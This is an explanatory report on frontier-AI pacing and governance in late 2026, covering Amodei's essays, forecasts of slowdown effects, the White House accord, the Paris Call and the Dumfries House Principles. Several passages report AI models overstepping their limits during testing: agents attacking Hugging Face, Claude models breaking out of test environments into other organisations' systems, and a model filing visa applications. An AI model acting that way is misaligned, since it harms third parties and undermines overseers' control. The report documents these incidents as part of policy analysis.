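Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is not nearly enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

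Amodei's figures support Lifland's view that a long slowdown needs an international agreement. It is much less certain that an American pause would lead to one, and if it didn't, the United States would lose part of its lead. ABC News reports that Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction while leaving each side a deterrent. But the labs have not yet agreed on what they would count in place of missiles.

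### What the companies did next

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November and listed steps that Anthropic had taken or would take on its own. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, before pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which is how well its behavior matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to any known or suspected safety or security incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was still dissatisfied in January.

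Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This directly slows recursive self-improvement by slightly delaying each new model's use in developing its successors. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

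Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how much such steps would achieve. The table gives the median estimates, which Lifland describes as highly uncertain.

| Step | Later automation of all AI research | Later automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

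In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and working with existing models during the delay, so pretraining may start in January with a better training recipe.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, while Lifland was considering when dangerous AI would arrive. Both may be right, because a company can give up a real part of its lead without slowing the world's AI progress much. In that case, the delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than of slower progress in frontier AI.

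In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computers for a later stage of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. METR's staff might also notice, and a company with public shareholders takes a legal risk if it misdescribes its plans. These are decent reasons to believe the pause is real, but they don't show what Anthropic would have done without it.

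Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, so investors did not seem worried. One day's rise can't be tied to one piece of news, but it weakens the idea that investors always punish a lab for being careful.

Amodei thinks one company's restraint can spread to others. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. Altman's promise of evaluators, two and a half hours after Amodei's, fits this "race to the top", though evaluators are easier to copy than a delay. Mowshowitz replies that a lab has to stay near the front for others to copy it, so the strategy also speeds up the race for everyone. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

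The statements did not stop OpenAI from releasing stronger models. It released Astra after the September postponement, and by late November commentators were already discussing a 6.2 version. But that month it also published a record of its training progress that was useful to competitors.

### Did development slow down?

The record, published on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), measures pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability p, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large sample. A model that always gave the correct piece a 25% chance would have a loss of about 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

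Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain et al., 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up, although the break at OpenAI came some months before the summer. The record can't show whether anyone slowed down after 12 September, because it covers at most ten weeks after that date. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a model ready in November had probably begun training before the statements.

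The acceleration may also be partly temporary. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed an old problem and then quickly used computing power it had been unable to use well. Progress could later return to roughly its former speed even if nobody chose to slow development. gw does not claim to have proved this, but METR's data do not rule it out.

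Two other measures, both indexes of what finished models can do, have stayed on trend, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Without a confirmed explanation, the same year of AI development looks dramatically faster on one measure and fairly ordinary on the other two.

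Much of the evidence predates the September statements, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Period it covers | Relation to 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI postpones Astra and its share sale | Days before the essay | Before |
| METR's review of Anthropic's threshold | Models of 15 July | Before |
| METR's estimate that Anthropic doubled its speed | October 2026 compared with a year earlier | Mostly before |
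| Faster-falling loss at OpenAI | Since February 2026 | Mostly before |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay and 14-day wait | From November 2026 | After, but too recent to show an effect |

Nothing here shows that frontier AI development as a whole has slowed. The only clear change is at one company, and its effect won't be visible in a finished model for some time.

### How slow is slow?

The September statements contained no number. Pachocki has since come closest to a common definition, with a proposal that Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Labs would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. As Kaplan describes it, the labs would do this individually, which probably makes it safer under antitrust law than a joint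 promise. It also means any lab could drop out.

Loss has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became too easy to be useful. It also reflects improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss to computing power alone, but was not sure it was the right measure for pacing development.

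Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in return on 4 December and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he warned that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated them the same. Second, such a limit would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Third, labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

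Lifland's group would instead cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. Amodei's waiting period is measured in days, which are easy to check, but someone must first decide whether a model advances the frontier, and Anthropic still decides this itself for its own models. By early December, the labs had several possible ways to measure the pace of development, but they had not agreed on what the pace should be under any of them.

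## The September 2026 White House accord

Seventeen days after the chief executives called for a slower pace, President Trump and six companies signed a joint safety pledge that contains no promise to slow down. Trump published it on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The text is one page long, and the signatures are on a second page. "Super intelligence" normally means AI far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for AI in general. On 29 September he also ordered federal agencies to use the term his way, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

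The accord is mainly about who checks a company's safety work. Each signatory promised four "layers": controls on its models, an internal team to monitor those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board of directors to oversee the rest. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord has no thresholds of intolerable risk, and no company promised to hold back a model that proved too dangerous.

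### Zuckerberg's draft

According to Gold (2026) in Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the idea came out of a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests.

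Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

Drafting the accord took about a week, whereas the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out what its members would share with one another. Haste probably explains some of the accord's vagueness, and Meta's interests may explain some of the rest. Earlier that month, Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were planning. That body would certify auditors, but under the accord each company picks its own.

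Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". The text is weak, but his defence is reasonable because Amodei and Musk, who both signed within hours of meeting with him, might not have agreed to anything stricter.

### What the companies promised

Signatories agreed to run "robust internal controls" that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Including training makes sense because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, not while working for a customer.

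The controls must cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The word "like" makes these areas examples, so a company that monitors only these three has arguably complied. The accord doesn't mention radiological weapons or models that copy themselves, both of which the 2023 commitments named. It also omits the automation of AI research, which most safety frameworks cover and which was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down. It sets no level of danger at which a company has to act.

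One promise sets a required result rather than a procedure. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino links this wording to incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures. This is the easiest promise in the accord to test, because whether a model broke into a system is a factual question, although a company could still argue about what it had intended.

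The internal team must make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The signatories did not agree to let this team stop a release, and they did not say whom it would answer to. On the day of the lunch, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The staff who saw the danger lacked the power to make anyone act on it.

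The board committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, so a warning could reach the directors even if the chief executive disagreed with it. This works only if managers don't edit the reports first, and the accord doesn't forbid them to. The accord also requires the committee to be "independent" but doesn't define the word. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

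### What an external auditor would check

Outsiders have most to gain from the external auditor, who must assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The auditor does not have to judge whether those controls are adequate. A company that decides to screen only one conversation in every thousand for help with biological weapons can get a clean report if the auditor finds that it does exactly this.

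Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticizes the accord in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026). His main objection, which the accord's wording supports, is that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord also leaves open what an auditor must be able to see. A company would have an external auditor whether it gave that auditor unreleased models, incident logs and private conversations with staff, much as Anthropic has done for METR, or just a folder of documents prepared by its lawyers. The companies also did not agree on how often audits must take place, who pays for them, or whether anyone outside the company may read the results.

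A company may use "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor usually checks whether an organisation follows its own procedures, while an evaluator tests the model itself. A company that doesn't want outsiders to test its newest model can therefore choose an auditor.

Trump doubted that outsiders could do the work. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, as quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He had a point about the shortage of people with the right skills, but the pledge relies on them.

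The accord omits familiar promises to protect model weights, report incidents, publish safety results and give the government early access to models. A separate executive order from June 2026 addresses early access. The accord also makes no special provision for models whose weights anyone can download. Meta has published many of these models and cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers.

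The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, but a presidential signature does not exempt these meetings from antitrust law.

The accord addresses future law in one sentence near the end: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories then commit to the four layers whether or not any law requires them, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They treated binding rules only as a possibility, whereas the companies that signed in 2023 expected such rules to replace their pledge.

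### Six signatures and two absences

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI. Sam Altman was giving a speech at the company's developer conference that day.

Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, also attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the two earlier pledges, as the table shows.

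| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes (joined in 2025) | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have given a public reason for not signing. Both build their own models, though they could argue that they mainly host other companies' models and that the accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models. But Nvidia signed, although it is best known for its chips.

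Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, so it does not cover Amazon's Nova models or Microsoft's MAI models. It still covers Claude and ChatGPT when they run in Amazon or Microsoft data centres, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed for their own models. Staying out probably gives Amazon and Microsoft little commercial advantage, since a signatory can comply without delaying anything. The larger loss is the pressure they could have put on a lab that broke its commitments, as suppliers of computing power, although nobody asked them to do so. Google is the only one of the three big cloud companies in the accord.

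### The Super Intelligence Force

When the companies signed the accord, nobody had the job of checking whether they complied. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Within a week he announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

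Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

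The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can't fine a company, demand documents or stop a launch. But its members have powers in their own jobs. The FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers, and the Defense Department can decide whose AI to buy. Labs therefore have reasons to cooperate with these officials.

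Its first "action" came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). If the incident happened after 29 September, it would be hard to reconcile with the promise about unintended access to technical systems.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reporting is not among the four layers, so within about two weeks the government was asking for more than the companies had agreed to. If the 120 days began with the charter, they will end on 12 February 2027.

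Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the model for the standards authority that three of the labs were planning. Such an organisation could supply what the accord lacks, including a common definition of an adequate audit.

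### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first dates, which the White House published that evening. The dates in the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, who took them from the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
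| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee for a compliance review |

Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), but some reports make the dates sound compulsory. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the companies "must" hire auditors, though he adds that they face no penalty if they don't.

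The White House statement supports Semafor's account. It lists commitments by the companies, but describes the board meeting only as an aim. Stan concludes that the pledges remain voluntary. The deadlines are therefore official, but a company that misses one would break a public promise to the government rather than a law.

They are still an improvement on the September text, which had no dates. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, so from 1 January anyone can ask a company for its auditor's name. But the audit itself has no deadline, and each company writes its own minimum standards, which need not match a rival's.

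The standards and the board meeting have the same deadline, so a committee could meet on 31 January to review compliance with rules the company adopted the day before, and it might have no audit to read. The first meeting will probably be more useful for setting up the committee than for finding failures.

The companies may also struggle to hire auditors. They had four weeks from the meeting to the end of December, and few organisations know how to examine a frontier model. Large consulting firms have plenty of staff, but most of those staff have never tested an AI system for dangerous abilities. A rushed company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor who can do little more than check paperwork.

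### How much the companies already did

Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. The record of the earlier pledges supports this, at least for the leading labs.

| Layer | What already existed on 29 September |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | All six companies had published a safety framework |
| Internal team | Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI had an internal group advising on safety |
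| External auditor or evaluator | Anthropic had announced its partnership with Accenture; OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators |
| Board committee | OpenAI had created a board committee on safety in 2024; Anthropic sent its risk decisions to its board |

Anthropic may therefore have met the deadline for hiring an auditor 11 days before it signed the accord. OpenAI had to turn an existing promise into a contract. The accord changed little for these two companies. It is less demanding than what they had already planned because it does not require an auditor to work inside the company.

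The other companies have more to do under the accord, especially xAI and Nvidia, whose safety frameworks had larger gaps. Giving an auditor real access and letting a board committee read the findings would be a considerable change for xAI. It would also help the more careful labs, which have little reason to trust a rival whose safety work they can't see. But xAI and Nvidia also have the most freedom to comply with little effort, because they define the controls their auditors will check.

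### Who would notice a breach?

If a company's controls failed, its internal team, its auditor and its board committee should be the first to know. The company employs the team and pays the auditor, and the directors owe their duties to the company. None of them has to report the failure to the public, the government or the other signatories. The accord says it aims, in part, to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it doesn't require the companies to show them anything.

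Of the five commitments in the December table, the roadmap is the only one the companies have to announce publicly. Reporters will probably learn whether each company has hired an auditor, since a company that has will want people to know. They will have much more trouble finding out whether the auditor saw anything important or whether the board committee asked difficult questions.

Employees may be the most likely source of information. The *Times* article about ignored warnings at OpenAI drew on company emails, so somebody had shown them to a reporter. But leaks are irregular and often come after the damage, and in that case they came months after the warnings.

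The task force could ask the companies for their audit reports, but it has not publicly said that it will, and a company could refuse. The accord sets up the audits but does not provide for the companies to share the reports with each other. They could still do so at their regular meetings. If the race resembles the stag hunt, seeing an honest audit of a rival could change a company's behavior without any threat of punishment.

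If the race is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, better detection helps only when a penalty follows, and the accord has none.

### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the administration announced no means of enforcing it. In practice, a moral obligation affects a company if somebody can punish it for breaking its word, and a few people might do so.

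The most obvious pressure to comply comes from customers, employees and investors. A chief executive who signed beside the president and then skipped the audit would face unpleasant questions from them. But the earlier pledges showed that this pressure fades. Several companies missed the Seoul deadline by a year or more and kept their customers.

Deception law is another possibility, for the same reasons that applied to the 2023 commitments. The accord makes some cases easier to prove, because it is easier to establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December than whether it "prioritised" research. Ferguson, whose agency, the FTC, would bring a federal case, is a vice chair of the task force. But Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

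Private lawsuits may matter more. In an accident case, a court often asks what a reasonable company would have done. The six companies have now declared that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". A signatory that skipped them would find it awkward to argue later that they were unnecessary. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, Duball reports. That attack happened before the accord, but plaintiffs could cite the accord in a lawsuit over a later one.

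The government could also punish a company informally, for instance by giving a contract to a competitor. This could be expensive for the company, but it would make a poor rule because officials can punish a company they dislike and spare one they favour, regardless of what either has done about safety. A lab that expects this will put its effort into staying on good terms with the administration, which may have little to do with how carefully it tests its models.

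### A start, or a substitute for law?

Much of the disagreement over the accord is about what to compare it with. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a path towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), he calls the accord a positive step in many ways but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

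His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. None of the four layers addresses the race between companies, though Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in that race would reduce the danger.

Other critics want things the accord doesn't attempt. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, described the accord's contents as voluntary commitments. It also covered the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations added talks with China and the security of downloadable models to the task force's list of priorities.

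The defenders are right that the accord did not replace a stricter rule. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" earlier proposals from Congress. Without the accord, xAI and Nvidia would probably not have promised to hire an auditor by the end of the year. The defenders have a fairly strong case on the narrow question of whether the companies should have signed.

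It is less clear that the accord makes a law more likely. Amodei called it "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Trump's adviser David Sacks, who had dared the labs to slow down on their own two weeks earlier, announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which legislators who don't want to act can cite. Legislators who want a law could copy the four layers into a bill, and six of the companies it would bind have already said in writing that they consider the measures critical.

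## The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Governments outside the United States also wanted promises from the labs that autumn. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On 4 December, King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about how people should develop and use AI.

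### Who signed in Paris

About 50 people took part in Macron's talks, in Paris or by video, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories and four supporting research and advocacy groups.

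A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but left out Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which explains the added countries but not Sakana AI's absence.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had joined the talks. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are not on either list, so Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to sign both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

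The support of ten companies is less broad than it sounds, because several of them don't compete at the frontier. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with AI presenters. Five of the ten (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had already signed the stricter Seoul commitments.

### What the Paris signatories promised

The first part of the declaration is about evaluation. Governments, researchers and companies agreed to build a common framework for judging the risks of frontier models, publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and create a public repository. Each lab currently reports its tests in its own way, so a standard format would make models easier to compare even if they didn't have to pass any of the tests.

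The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Some flexibility makes sense, since Synthesia's presenters don't need to be tested for whether they can help someone make nerve gas. But the signatories didn't name anyone to decide when a test is appropriate, so in practice the developer decides. The same sentence also makes this support "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already keeps outsiders out could argue that it complies.

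The signatories also said they were committed to sharing information and to early warning systems. But in the detailed text, they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no time limit for an alert, so a company that waited a month to report an escaped AI agent would not clearly have broken its commitment.

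Developers made a firmer promise about shutdown, committing to have ways to stop any model under their control, including during training and internal use. The promise covers tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator with access could check whether the shutdown mechanism works, but the company still decides when to use it.

Governments also made commitments, promising confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about large-scale risks without fear of retaliation. These channels may be more useful than the promise on testing, since outsiders otherwise have to rely on leaks.

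The signatories also promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. This adds little where a standard is already law, but it could become important later if an authority recognises a standard without making it compulsory, because the signatories would have promised to follow it anyway. The commitment is weaker for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft because their relevant authority is presumably American, and the US government did not sign.

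The declaration contains no deadlines and no shared limit on risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised it for lacking enforcement. That criticism is hard to dispute, since the declaration sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

Macron does not appear to have answered CeSIA directly. On the day of the signing, he said he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists them as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. His summary is stronger than the declaration, which provides for independent assessment only where appropriate. "Everyone" is also too strong if it includes Bessent, whose government signed nothing.

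### The King's meeting and the question of signatures

The Dumfries House Principles began with a private meeting on 17 September at Dumfries House, the headquarters of the King's charity in Ayrshire, Scotland. Stan (2026) reported in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* that the King was bringing together about 30 AI leaders and that a royal official expected him to listen rather than give his views. The King did give some views in his opening remarks, which Chan (2026) quoted in *The king and AI*. He called AI's rapid advance "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked the executives for reassurance that people would not lose control of their destiny.

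The guests included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Afterwards the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, developed the text with participants over 11 weeks of talks. The King later mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell which company objected to what, or which proposals the drafters dropped.

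News reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), describes the principles only as "developed with" the companies.

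*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) supports the Reuters report. It names no signatories, but lists "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies among the contributors to the principles. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) says the King's charity likewise thanks those who attended the meeting and contributed. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that the principles have no list of signatories.

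The companies therefore took part, but there is no public evidence that they signed. OpenAI came closest to an endorsement when George Osborne, who leads its work with national governments, said "we welcome" the principles. An employee who joins a discussion does not necessarily commit the employer to its conclusions, so anyone who later accuses a company of breaking the principles will have to address whether it ever agreed to them.

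### The ten principles

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten. In short:

1. AI is "an essential engine of human progress".
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and should not go unaccountable.
5. Humans must remain accountable "where stakes are ultimate".
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
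7. AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design".
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI should expand opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI should extend the benefits of education for young and disadvantaged people.

AI companies are unlikely to object to any of these principles. It would also be hard to prove that a company had broken one, since two people can disagree about whether the same launch was prudent.

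The "practical implications" attached to each principle, which Thesis9 describes from a Politico report, are more specific. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Anyone can check whether such an appeal exists, but the hospital or court using the AI would usually have to provide it, so the lab that built the model would have little to do. Others are about protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation, and consulting communities before building data centres.

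Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and international cooperation. The lack of fines is not a failure by Ditchley's own standards, because it did not set out to design a regulatory system. Russell's objection still applies, because the principles leave each company to make its own decisions.

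### A model that outside testers have flagged

Suppose a lab is a week from launching a model when its outside testers report that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a dangerous virus, and they advise against release. The table shows what the Paris Call and the ten principles would require.

| | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lab have to let outsiders test the model? | Only "where appropriate" | None of the ten mentions outside testing |
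| Must it publish the finding? | It must disclose known risks, but has no deadline | AI should be "transparent", with no stated duty to publish |
| Must it warn governments or other labs? | It recognises the value of sharing signs of serious harm | None of the ten mentions warnings |
| Must it delay the launch? | No, unless an applicable national standard requires it | No, although prudence is "common sense" |
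| Must somebody answer for the decision? | It must work towards clearly defined responsibilities | A human should be accountable |

One chief executive might delay the launch for two months while the lab fixes the problem. Another might mention the risk in the model's documentation and launch on time. Both would arguably have kept the promises made in Paris. The executive who launched on time could also claim to have followed the Dumfries House Principles, since the first principle gives a reason to release the model, the second gives a reason to wait, and neither takes priority.

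The Seoul commitments come closer to settling the matter, because labs that signed them promised not to release a model they could not bring back under their own risk thresholds.

A rule that settled the matter might forbid release until the same testers had confirmed a fix. It would need to define a serious finding, specify who qualifies as a tester and set out how a lab could appeal a mistaken report. A company could object to any of these details.

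### Why broad wording attracts more companies and settles less

Suppose ten companies are considering a declaration, and each has a one-in-five chance of rejecting any given clause. If the declaration has one clause, eight companies sign on average. If it has five clauses and the objections are independent, each company has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of accepting them all, so about three sign on average.

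The drafters then add "where appropriate" to every clause, which cuts the chance that a company objects to any given clause to one in 50. The probability of accepting all five rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and nine companies sign. The extra six signed without changing their minds about outside testing, because they can now decide that the clause does not apply to them. In reality, a company that dislikes one strict rule probably dislikes others too, so support would still fall as the drafters added clauses, but less steeply.

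Broad wording also makes each signature less informative to rivals. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that its competitor is careful. A careful company would certainly sign a vague pledge, but a careless one would sign it 90% of the time, so a signature would raise the lab's estimate only to about 43%. If the pledge were precise enough that careless companies signed only 30% of the time, the estimate would rise to 69%. Only the precise pledge would raise the estimate above the 50% threshold at which care became the better choice in the stag hunt.

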